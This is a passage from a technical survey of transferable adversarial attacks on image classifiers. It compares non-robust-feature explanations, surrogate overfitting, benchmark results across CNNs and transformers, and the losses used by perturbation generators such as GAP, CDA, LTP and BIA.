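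Other researchers questioned how much the relabelling experiment shows. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. This objection is weaker for the fixed-label version, where robust features point to the wrong answer. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* suggests that the new classifier may simply recover the old one by learning from its answers, a process known as distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights. It could only be copying its features, as they had proposed.

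Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have no such content. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky, and other networks will respond to the blue as well. To remove such shared cues, Nakkiran added ten other networks $f_i$ to the attack and minimised

$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big],$$

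which moves the surrogate $f$ towards the wrong label $t$ while the other ten keep the correct label $y$. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the budget was 8/255.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on a newly trained ResNet-18 | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the relabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterated attack | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Attack built not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

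The two attacks have almost equal matched scores, yet one transfers half the time and the other almost never. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and said they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features. They also pointed out that a new classifier learns nothing from the examples that do not transfer, as their explanation predicts. Finding perturbations that transfer well but from which a classifier learns nothing would be strong evidence against that explanation.

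The ordinary attack gave 23.7%, well below the 43.7% in the original experiment. Nakkiran's classifier gave the wrong, relabelled answer 40.4% of the time, more often than the right one, so the visible features outweighed the hidden ones. Under a Euclidean limit, right answers were more common than relabelled ones, at 33.2% to 27.3%. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the attack settings.

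In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how general non-robust features are. They trained networks on non-robust images by three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches of a picture. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's output and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and supervised training was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for images restricted to robust features. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

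Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. When an attack is tested under conditions it was not trained for, the training method can therefore matter more than the architecture. However, they used a perturbation budget of only 4/255, and a larger one might overcome the difference between training methods.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) instead treats non-robust features as small patterns entangled with the larger ones that people recognise. If this is right, robust classifiers should make better surrogates, and the paper reports that they do for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

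### Overfitting to the surrogate

Nakkiran's two attacks show that an attack's success on the surrogate can reveal little about how well it will work on other models. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) compares this to overfitting, where a model fits its training data closely but does poorly on new data.

| Training a model | Building an attack |
|---|---|
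| Adjusts the parameters | Adjusts the perturbation |
| Fits the training data | Fools the surrogate |
| Should work on new data | Should work on new models |
| Generalisation gap | Transfer gap |

This would explain why, in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the iterated attack worked better than the single-step attack on the surrogate but worse on several other models. It also suggests that using more surrogates or varying the input during the attack could help, much as extra data and augmentation help in training.

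Another remedy is to look for a flat maximum, a region where the surrogate's loss is high and changes little. If a second model's loss resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced, an example at a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may have a much lower loss on the second model, while an example in a flat region keeps a high loss. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* measures flatness by the largest gradient near the adversarial example, and reports that penalising this gradient greatly improves transfer.

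*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compares nine attacks built on Inception v3. Without exception, the attacks transferred better when the loss around their adversarial examples was flatter, meaning it varied less. The attacks also differed in other ways, so this comparison cannot show that flatness caused the better transfer. Flatness is also not sufficient, because an example in a flat region where the loss is low does not fool the model. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes keeping the loss high while flattening it as a significant challenge.

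Results for targeted attacks do not clearly show that extra steps on the surrogate eventually harm transfer, as they should if overfitting were the whole explanation. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) tested Logit, an attack that takes 300 steps. Examples built with it on ResNet-152 made Inception v3 predict the chosen label in 10.1% of cases, against 2.8% for DIM, which takes 20 steps. Logit also uses a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra steps.

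Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, turn the analogy into a bound for targeted attacks. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all classifiers that do well on the task, including the surrogate $h_s$ and the victim $h_b$. Write $E(h)$ for the share of adversarial images that $h$ does not assign to the chosen label, and $d(h,h')$ for the share on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree. Hats mark values measured on a sample. With high probability,

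$$E(h_b) \le \hat E(h_s) + \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \hat d(h,h') + \Omega.$$

If the victim does not output the label the attacker chose, then either the surrogate does not output it either or the two models disagree, so $E(h_b) \le E(h_s) + d(h_s,h_b)$. The attacker cannot measure the disagreement $d(h_s,h_b)$ without the victim, but it is at most the largest disagreement between any two members of $\mathcal{H}$. The term $\Omega$ accounts for using a sample of images instead of all possible images, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as minor.

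In a hypothetical example, a surrogate error of 2% and a largest disagreement of 10% would guarantee success on at least 88% of images, ignoring $\Omega$. The guarantee requires the victim to belong to $\mathcal{H}$ and the new images to come from the same distribution as the sample. It also requires a measure of disagreement that satisfies the triangle inequality, which the first step uses. The share of differing labels satisfies it, but cross-entropy, the loss used to train the attack to push images towards the chosen label, does not.

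The bound is uninformative when its right-hand side approaches 100%, and a single resistant model in $\mathcal{H}$ is enough to cause this. Zhao and colleagues' own attack, M3D, reached the chosen label on 98.33% of images for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.85% for an adversarially trained one, so the two models must disagree on at least 97.48% of the images. If both belong to $\mathcal{H}$, the bound allows an error of 99.15% or more on every victim, including VGG-19, where the actual error was 7.59%. A broad $\mathcal{H}$ will usually contain such a pair, because performing well on ordinary images does little to constrain how a classifier labels adversarial ones.

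M3D uses the bound as a guide to training. It trains a perturbation generator against two surrogates, which meanwhile learn to disagree on the generator's images while still classifying ordinary ones correctly. Two networks of one architecture can only reveal some of the possible disagreement, so their measured disagreement is not a safe substitute for the maximum in the bound. The idea still works well in practice. These are the targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

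| Surrogates during training | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 trained on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 71.26% | 78.36% | 24.18% |
| Two, trainable, no disagreement term | 76.86% | 79.51% | 31.48% |
| Two, trained to disagree | 92.41% | 93.85% | 65.36% |

Most of the gain comes from the disagreement term. This supports the idea that the simpler versions had overfitted to their surrogates, but it does not make the bound tighter. The term also exposes the generator to a wider variety of surrogates during training, which might help for the same reason an ensemble does. An experiment that matched this variety without maximising disagreement could separate the effect of variety from the effect of disagreement.

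### Perturbations that look like the target class

A generator for targeted attacks is trained on many images to make a classifier give all of them the target label. Adding a pattern that classifiers recognise as the target class would achieve this whatever the original image.

Yang and colleagues tested for such a pattern by classifying perturbations without the images they were made for. They trained a generator on Inception v3 and used it to make perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet images. They rescaled each perturbation from its small range around zero to the full pixel range of 0 to 255, then fed it alone to other classifiers. The mean confidence in the target class was 0.46 for DenseNet-201, 0.44 for Inception v4 and 0.35 for ResNet-152. For perturbations from MIM, which attacks each image separately, it was below 0.01.

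Their explanation is that classifiers trained on the same data learn similar features for a class, so they all recognise the pattern. This resembles the shared-features explanation, except that the pattern can be visible once enlarged. If this is right, a targeted attack should still work on a different picture or architecture, but should weaken when the attacked model learned the class from different data or has no such class.

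MIM is a weak comparison, because its targeted attacks from Inception v3 succeeded against other networks on at most about 1% of images. It shows that a perturbation that hardly transfers also resembles no particular class. A per-image attack that transfers well would be more informative, because if its perturbations also scored near zero on their own, resemblance to the target class could not be necessary for transfer.

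Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on two generators, M3D and the older TTP, and counted how often a classifier gave the enlarged perturbation the target label. M3D's perturbations received that label more often on every network, consistent with M3D's better transfer. But recognition of the perturbation alone is far from enough to explain the attack's success. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 assigned the target class to 17.62% of M3D's perturbations and 81.44% of the complete adversarial images. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, since stretching a perturbation with a budget of 16 multiplies its contrast by about eight and produces an image unlike anything in the training data. The rest would have to come from how the perturbation combines with the photograph, for instance by suppressing the evidence for the original class.

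## Per-image attacks tested on new models

Four large benchmarks measure how well per-image attacks keep working when the model changes. This report has already mentioned three of them, by Yu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues. The fourth is *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Surrogates | Undefended models | Images | Main budget |
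|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 12 | 7 | 18 | 5,000 | 16/255 |
| Li and colleagues | more than 30 | 10 | 25 | 5,000 | 8/255 |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | 23 | mainly ResNet-50 | 5 | 5,000 | 16/255 |
| Wang and colleagues | more than 100 | mainly ResNet-50 | 8 | 1,000 | 16/255 |

All four use ImageNet classifiers, so the surrogate and the victim sort pictures into the same categories.

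### From convolutional networks to other kinds of model

Most early transfer tests moved attacks between convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Yu and colleagues suspected that this made transfer look easier than it is, because these networks all have some of the same assumptions built in. They also tested attacks on three other kinds of network. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. Spiking networks pass on a pulse only when enough input has built up, and those tested were converted from convolutional networks. Dynamic networks process a small version of the picture first, then selected parts of it, and stop once their confidence is high enough.

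The table gives results for 40-step PGD, a standard form of the iterated gradient-sign attack. The percentages cover only images that fooled the surrogate.

| Victim | Kind | Built on ResNet-50 | Built on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 40.9% | 17.0% |
| Inception v3 | convolutional | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | matched | 10.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 2.3% | matched |
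| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 1.0% | 36.4% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| Spiking VGG-16 | spiking | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| GFNet on ResNet-50, small patches | dynamic | 7.7% | 7.9% |

Attacks generated on ResNet-50 work on VGG-16 about 17 times as often as on ViT-B/16. Architecture family is not the only factor, since Inception v3 is also convolutional but resists much better than VGG-16. Attacks transfer from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 four times as often as from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16.

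The figures for the spiking and dynamic networks are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues did not check that the spiking networks labelled the original pictures correctly, so some of the errors attributed to the attacks may be ones the networks would have made anyway. For the dynamic networks, they chose the confidence setting at which most attacks transferred least successfully.

Under their strictest protocol, an image counts only if it fools all 18 models. The best score is the 5.56% mentioned earlier, from DI, the attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step, with ViT-B/16 as surrogate. That amounts to 278 images, so the paper's statement that no single adversarial example transfers to all popular models is too strong. With a convolutional surrogate, the best score is 1.22%, from SGM on ResNet-50. SGM gives more weight to the part of the gradient that travels through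 a network's skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past some of its layers. (One entry for Inception v3 reads 1.40%, but its three scores appear to be out of order. As printed, the attack fools an average of 0.06 models, although the surrogate alone should contribute about one.)

A score under this protocol cannot exceed the success rate on the most resistant model. SGM fooled ViT-L/16 on only 4.78% of images, so that model accounts for much of SGM's low score. DI on ViT-B/16 fooled every victim on at least 19.8% of images, but its score is lower than that because it failed on different images for different victims.

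The ranking of the attacks also changed with the victim model. LinBP, which ignores some of the surrogate's non-linear steps when it computes gradients, beat SGM on VGG-16 (91.5% to 85.4%) but lost to it on ViT-B/16 (9.5% to 13.4%). IR discourages the pixels of a perturbation from depending on one another, while the momentum attack MI carries part of each step's direction over to the next. IR beat MI on both of those victims, but MI beat IR on the spiking VGG-16 (68.6% to 60.3%).

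Even attacks designed for transformers did not always improve transfer. In Yu and colleagues' table, adding one such attack, SE, to PGD on ViT-B/16 raised success on VGG-16 from 17.0% to 30.2% but lowered it on ViT-L/16 from 36.4% to 32.0% and on Swin-B from 14.0% to 9.6%. They nevertheless state that SE and another such method improved transfer to all victims.

### Attacks compared at equal cost

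Most of the computation in a per-image attack goes into computing gradients. Some newer methods average many gradients per step, each computed on a randomly altered copy of the image. If a paper compares such a method with an older one that computes only one gradient per step, readers can't tell whether an improvement comes from the new idea or the extra computation.

Li and colleagues tested three methods of this kind by building a matched-compute baseline for each. VT, for example, adds random noise to the picture and computes 20 gradients at every step, or about 2,000 over the benchmark's 100 steps, compared with 100 for the plain attack. VT's distinctive idea is to use the variation among gradients near the current picture to correct the next step. Its baseline kept the noise and averaged the 20 gradients, without this correction. Li and colleagues built similar baselines for IR, which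 randomly drops patches of the perturbation, and for TAIG, which follows a gradient accumulated over scaled versions of the picture.

In all three cases, the baseline was the stronger attack, leaving the victims with lower average accuracy than the published method did. The result was the same when the limit was on the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel. The three methods did improve on the plain attack, but probably because they average over altered copies, which any attack could do.

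Zhao, Zhang and colleagues asked a related question: which way of altering the copies works best if every attack gets the same number? They grouped attacks into five categories by the part of the process each one changes, and compared attacks only within a category. Each attack kept only its core technique, without the extras that its inventors had combined with it. These are the results for the category that alters the input, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and five copies per step:

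| Attack | Year | Alteration | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 2019 | Resizes and pads | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI | 2019 | Shifts | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| SI | 2020 | Scales pixel values | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| VT | 2021 | Adds noise | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Admix | 2021 | Mixes in another picture | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

DI, one of the two oldest methods, ranks first on every victim model, but it leads VT by only one point on ViT-B/16. The scores in that column also include about five points of errors the model made before any attack.

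With Inception v3 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as victim, VT succeeded on 68.62% of images with 20 copies, and DI succeeded on 65.38% with one copy. This unequal comparison made VT, the newer method, seem better, but DI reached 76.46% when it also used 20 copies.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues suggest that DI transfers best because its copies are the most varied. They measured variety by how much the alteration changed the surrogate's score for its top answer. DI had the highest value and Admix the lowest, but the explanation fits less well for the attacks in between. SI's copies were more varied than VT's by this measure, yet VT transferred better to all three victims in the table.

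The number of steps can also bias a comparison. Attacks that use momentum reached their best transfer within ten steps, and further steps sometimes made them worse. Other iterative attacks were still improving at ten steps, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran those for 50. Stopping every attack after ten steps therefore favours the momentum attacks. The researchers recommend plotting success on the victim model against the number of steps instead of reporting it at a single step count.

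### A stronger optimiser and unseen victims

A weak baseline, like unequal computation, can make a new method look better than it is. Many papers add their method to the plain iterated attack, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Li and colleagues looked for a better baseline by testing combinations of known techniques on ten surrogate models. The best combination adds noise, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes, shifts, and uses a look-ahead form of momentum. It alters only one copy of the image per step, so it needs no more gradients than the plain attack.

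The combination lowered the victims' average accuracy from 91.58% to 42.42%. Every victim had labelled all the original images correctly, so the average success rate rose from 8.4% to 57.6%. The kind of momentum hardly mattered, since three versions differed by at most 0.04 points. Adding SI or Admix made the attack slightly weaker.

They then added published methods to both starting points. The figures are the victims' average accuracy, so lower means a stronger attack.

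| Added method | With the plain attack | With the stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |

NAA and FIA both try to suppress the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's answer. ILA++ pushes a finished adversarial example further in one of the network's middle layers. NAA appears to help a lot when combined with the plain attack, but it adds nothing with the stronger optimiser, and FIA makes that attack less effective.

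Some methods still made attacks stronger. SGM lowered average accuracy from 45.24% to 24.27% with the transformer Swin-B as the surrogate. SE, which had mixed results in the tests by Yu and colleagues, lowered it from 36.58% to 18.61% with DeiT-B. MoreBayesian, which retrains the surrogate so that the attack can use many slightly different versions of it, lowered accuracy from 35.70% to 27.09% with ResNet-50.

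Researchers usually choose an attack's settings by trying them on some victim models. Reporting results on those same models may make the attack look better than it would on an unknown one. Li and colleagues tuned the methods on 500 separate images and the ten original models, then also tested them on 15 other victims, including several large models that were recent in 2023, such as ConvNeXt V2-L and EVA-02.

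| Attack | Accuracy of the original victims | Accuracy of the 15 held-out victims |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attack, average of ten surrogates | 91.58% | 93.36% |
| Stronger optimiser, average of ten surrogates | 42.42% | 52.65% |
| Stronger optimiser on DeiT-B | 36.58% | 48.85% |
| The same with SE | 18.61% | 36.42% |
| Stronger optimiser on ResNet-50 | 35.70% | 52.38% |
| The same with MoreBayesian | 27.09% | 47.13% |

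The stronger optimiser succeeds about 18% less often, in relative terms, on the held-out victim models than on the original ones. The plain attack, which was not part of the search for a better combination, succeeds about 21% less often. The new models are therefore probably just harder to fool, and the drop doesn't show that the stronger optimiser was fitted too closely to the original ones.

The benefit of the tuned methods shrinks more. SE's gain falls from 18.0 points to 12.4, and MoreBayesian's from 8.6 to 5.3. Some of that drop may come from tuning, but both methods still help on models that weren't used to choose their settings. The top of the ranking also changes slightly. On the held-out victims, the best single result comes from LinBP with ConvNeXt-B as surrogate, which leaves an average accuracy of 30.81%.

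### More than a hundred attacks from one surrogate

Wang and colleagues bring the record up to February 2026. They gave untargeted attacks ten steps and built most of them on ResNet-50. These are success rates for the plain attack and four others:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (matched) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient-sign | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
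| MI | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| VT with momentum | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 31.9% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

All five attacks almost always fool the surrogate, so they differ in how well they transfer to other models. On ViT, the transfer gap is 92.1 points for the plain attack and 9.2 for OPS. MEF looks for flat regions of the surrogate's loss, the approach described earlier under overfitting. OPS combines transformations of the image with random perturbations and accumulates gradients over the results.

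Given these results, the low transfer rates that Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 look like a limit of the attacks they tested. A convolutional surrogate can produce images that fool a transformer most of the time. It is less clear how much of the progress comes from better ideas, because Wang and colleagues did not give every attack the same amount of computation. They list OPS among the attacks that average over many transformed pictures, and they ask future papers to report how much computation their attacks use. Comparing OPS with a baseline that uses equal computation would show how much its particular choice of transformations adds.

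In their tables, newer attacks are also not always better. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which both came after VT, reached only 13.2% and 15.1% on ViT, less than half of VT's rate. The number of copies matters when comparing DI with Admix. Admix did better here, at 32.5% against 27.5% on ViT, whereas DI did better when both used the same number of copies. But DEM, which averages over several resized copies and so resembles DI with more computation, reached 48.2%.

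Targeted attacks have improved as well. Yu and colleagues found success rates close to zero for most targeted attacks and victims. But L2T, which learns at each step which combination of transformations to apply, made ViT give the chosen wrong answer for 41.5% of images and Swin for 84.3% when run for 300 steps. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere Attack the state of the art among targeted attacks that transform the input, though it reached 23.0% and 54.7% on the same victims. Their discussion omits L2T, perhaps because it began as an untargeted method. OPS, the best untargeted attack, reached only 13.0% on ViT when it had to produce a chosen label.

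### Where the benchmarks agree and disagree

Three of the benchmarks report an ordinary iterated attack from ResNet-50 at 16/255 on roughly the same victims.

| Benchmark | VGG-16 or VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 40.9% | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |

All three benchmarks rank the victims in the same order, from VGG, the easiest to fool, to ViT, the hardest, but their success rates on ViT differ by a factor of nine. Errors the victim made before the attack explain only about five percentage points of the highest success rate. The number of steps doesn't explain much either, because 40 steps in one benchmark gave results close to ten steps in another.

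A more likely cause is that a name such as "ResNet-50" can refer to several sets of trained parameters. Wang and colleagues note that the widely used torchvision library now offers more robust ResNets, trained with stronger data augmentation, and recommend using them. None of the benchmarks tests how much the choice of parameters affects success rates. Until one does, a success rate from one paper is a poor baseline for an attack in another, even if the model names and the budget match.

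Attack names can be misleading in the same way. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, TI did worse than plain PGD on VGG-16 (31.2% against 40.9%). In the benchmark by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, TI did better than PGD on VGG-19 (96.1% against 72.7%). The two groups probably tested different versions of TI. Its inventors proposed blurring the gradient as a quick approximation to shifting the picture many times, and Yu and colleagues describe TI as a blurring method. Li and colleagues shifted the picture itself because they found that this worked better, and the settings listed by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also specify a range of shifts.

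The results for VT also conflict, but with no obvious explanation. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, Yu and colleagues found that adding VT to the momentum attack lowered success on VGG-16 from 62.0% to 56.9%. Wang and colleagues found that it raised success from 57.9% to 70.8%.

**Budget.** With the stronger optimiser, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 nearly halved the accuracy left after the attack, from 42.42% to 22.73%. Changing the budget can also change which surrogate works better. Using the same optimiser, Li and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 was a better surrogate than an adversarially trained one at 8/255, leaving an average accuracy of 35.70% against 43.00%, but a worse one at 16/255, leaving 15.30% against 9.67%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar change on ViT-B/16, where an adversarially trained surrogate's advantage over the ordinary one grew from 5 points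 at 8/255 to 52 at 16/255. They point out that this surrogate was trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, so even the surrogate is hard to fool with an attack limited to that size.

Attacks with the same budget may change a picture by different amounts, because the budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels reach that limit. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured the average squared change on a logarithmic scale. Converted back from that scale, the change is about twice as large for MI as for PGD, which may explain part of MI's better transfer. DI changes pictures by almost the same amount as PGD, so larger changes can't explain its much greater success.

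**Surrogate.** Li and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates, but the advantage depends on the attack. With the plain attack, ResNet-50 was the best of their ten surrogates. With the stronger optimiser, ViT-B was better than ResNet-50 by 3 points on the original victims and 10 on the held-out ones. Yu and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. PGD fooled slightly more of the 18 models when built on VGG-16 than on ViT-B/16 (5.5 against 5.1 on average), while DI fooled many more when built on ViT-B/16 (9.4 against 6.6).

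How well a model works as a surrogate depends on its training as well as its architecture. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share one architecture but were trained differently. When Li and colleagues used SE with each of them as the surrogate, the victims' average accuracy was 35.93%, 18.61% and 24.70%, respectively.

The newest attacks have mostly not been tested on the newest models. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses transformers designed in 2020 and 2021, which are older than several of the held-out models that Li and colleagues used in 2023. OPS may therefore succeed less often on more recent classifiers than the 90.6% it achieved on ViT.

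*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, a September 2026 paper, tests an attack on Vision Mamba and MambaVision, newer models that process image patches with state-space layers, an alternative to the transformer's all-to-all comparison. The attack alters the image with a text-guided editor and has no limit on how much it can change each pixel. In the main test, it can also query the victim model up to 100 times and use the feedback. That test therefore measures a different threat from the transfer of small perturbations.

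## How attacks that are trained once and reused are built

Unlike a per-image attack, one that is trained once and reused has to work on pictures that played no part in building it.

### One pattern for every picture

The simplest attack of this kind is a universal perturbation $v$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set two conditions for it. The pattern must stay within a size limit $\xi$, and it must change the classifier's label $\hat k$ on at least a share $1-\delta$ of natural images:

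$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat k(x+v) \ne \hat k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of all natural images. The algorithm has only a sample from $\mu$, and it passes over that sample repeatedly until the fooling rate on the sample reaches $1-\delta$. Since this stopping rule guarantees a high fooling rate on the sample, testing whether the second condition holds requires other images.

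Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their attacks from about ten images per category in ImageNet's training set and tested them on the 50,000 images in its validation set. The attacks' success rate dropped only slightly on the new images for all six networks, by at most 1.9 percentage points under the per-pixel limit.

A network has many universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images used to build the perturbation and ran the algorithm again, they got patterns that looked similar but were almost at right angles to one another, with a cosine of at most 0.1. This may be why training on known patterns is a weak defence. After they retrained the network VGG-F on images carrying perturbations from a pool of ten, a new perturbation computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before retraining.

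### Training a perturbation generator

Poursaeed and colleagues replaced this algorithm with a neural network. Their attack, GAP, includes the generator described earlier, which fits a perturbation to each picture, and a version that turns a fixed random pattern into a universal perturbation. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, the fitted perturbations succeeded much more often, averaging 89.1% over ten target classes, against 52.0% for universal ones.

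In untargeted attacks on VGG-16, however, the universal version did slightly better, at 83.7% against 80.8% for the generator that receives the picture. That generator could ignore the picture and always output the same pattern, so its best possible result can't be worse than the universal one. Its training must have fallen short of that best result.

Later generators follow much the same procedure:

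1. The generator $G$ takes a batch of training images $x$ and outputs images of the same size, with no limit on how much they differ from the originals.
2. A projection brings each output back within the budget $\epsilon$, giving the altered image $x'$.
3. The surrogate processes $x'$ and, for most attacks, also $x$. Its parameters stay frozen.
4. A loss measures how far the attack has succeeded, using the surrogate's class scores or its internal features.
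5. The gradient of the loss passes back through the surrogate and the projection to the generator, and the optimiser updates only the generator's weights.

After training, attacking a new picture takes one pass through the generator and one projection. Several papers call the frozen surrogate a "discriminator", a term from generative adversarial networks, where the discriminator is trained too. These attacks usually keep it fixed, but M3D, described earlier, trains it.

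The projection can work in two ways. GAP's generator outputs a perturbation and multiplies all of it by one factor, so that the largest change fits the budget. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, which introduced the attack CDA, instead clips each pixel separately:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x-\epsilon))\big).$$

The outer clip keeps the colours valid. If the budget is 10 and the generator outputs changes of 40, 10 and −5 to three pixels, scaling reduces them to 10, 2.5 and −1.25, while clipping gives 10, 10 and −5. Clipping therefore tends to use more of the budget.

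Details such as the projection and training settings can matter more than the loss. Poursaeed and colleagues reported that GAP fooled its own surrogate, VGG-16, on 80.8% of images. Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), reported 99.9% for GAP with the same surrogate and the same perturbation limit of 10. The projection or the training settings probably explain the difference. In Nakka and Salzmann's comparison, GAP and CDA, which use different losses, were only 3 percentage points apart on average on new models.

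### Losses based on class scores

Write $s(x)$ for the surrogate's class scores, $\mathrm{CE}(s, y)$ for the cross-entropy between those scores and a label $y$, and $t$ for the label a targeted attack aims at. GAP minimises

$$-\log \mathrm{CE}(s(x'), y) \quad \text{(untargeted)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \log \mathrm{CE}(s(x'), t) \quad \text{(targeted)}.$$

Training with these losses on many pictures prepares the generator for new pictures of the same kind, but the losses involve only one model, the surrogate. To prepare the generator for new models, Poursaeed and colleagues suggest adding up the losses from several surrogates, with more weight on those that are harder to fool.

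CDA is meant to survive a change in the kind of picture as well. Its generator maximises a "relativistic" loss, which compares the scores of the altered picture with those of the original:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(s(x') - s(x),\ y\big).$$

The label can be the surrogate's own prediction, so the training pictures need no labels.

Suppose, for example, that the surrogate gives a clean picture scores of 8, 2 and 0 for three classes, the first of which is correct, and that the generator has not yet changed these scores. The correct class then has a probability of 0.997. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to that class's score is the probability minus one, or only −0.003. The relativistic loss instead uses the differences between the perturbed and clean scores, which are all zero here, so each class gets a probability of one third and the gradient is −0.67. The generator therefore gets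 a strong training signal even from pictures that the surrogate classifies with confidence.

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports that the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 79.21% to 86.95% for a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152. The paper attributes this to a contrast between clean and altered pictures that does not depend on the kind of picture. But a stronger training signal might help just as much without any change in the pictures, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

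The targeted version of CDA minimises $\mathrm{CE}(s(x'), t) + \mathrm{CE}(s(x), y)$. The second term depends only on the clean picture and the frozen surrogate, so the generator can't affect it. The first term is GAP's targeted loss without the logarithm.

### Losses based on internal features

Nakka and Salzmann argue that losses based on class scores overfit to the training data, because they depend on where one classifier draws its boundaries. Their attack, LTP, uses the features $\phi(x)$ that the surrogate computes at a middle layer. The generator maximises the squared distance

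$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|^2.$$

LTP is designed to work when the model, data or task changes. Early layers of a network respond to colours and edges, while late layers respond to whole objects, which depend on the task. Middle layers respond to textures, which are useful to many networks.

Nakka and Salzmann checked whether networks share these features by comparing layers with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that reaches 1 for equivalent representations. The layers that worked best for the attack scored 0.75 between VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, and 0.76 between ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. An earlier pair of layers in ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.83, so similarity alone doesn't explain why the middle layers worked best. Nakka and Salzmann's other reason, that early features take a large perturbation to disrupt, would explain why the most similar layers are not the best ones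 to attack.

BIA, a generator attack from 2022, also uses middle-layer features but minimises their cosine similarity, as Jeong and colleagues describe:

$$\cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big).$$

The two losses reward different changes. If the features go from (3, 4) to (6, 8), LTP's squared distance is 25, but BIA's cosine similarity stays at 1 because the direction is the same. If they go to (4, −3), the squared distance is 50 and the cosine falls to 0. Strengthening all the features in proportion therefore doesn't improve BIA's loss. BIA is mainly meant for attacking classifiers for image domains that the attacker has no data from.

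GAMA, FACL and PDCL build on BIA's loss, according to Jeong and colleagues. In outline, each minimises

$$\cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{guide}},$$

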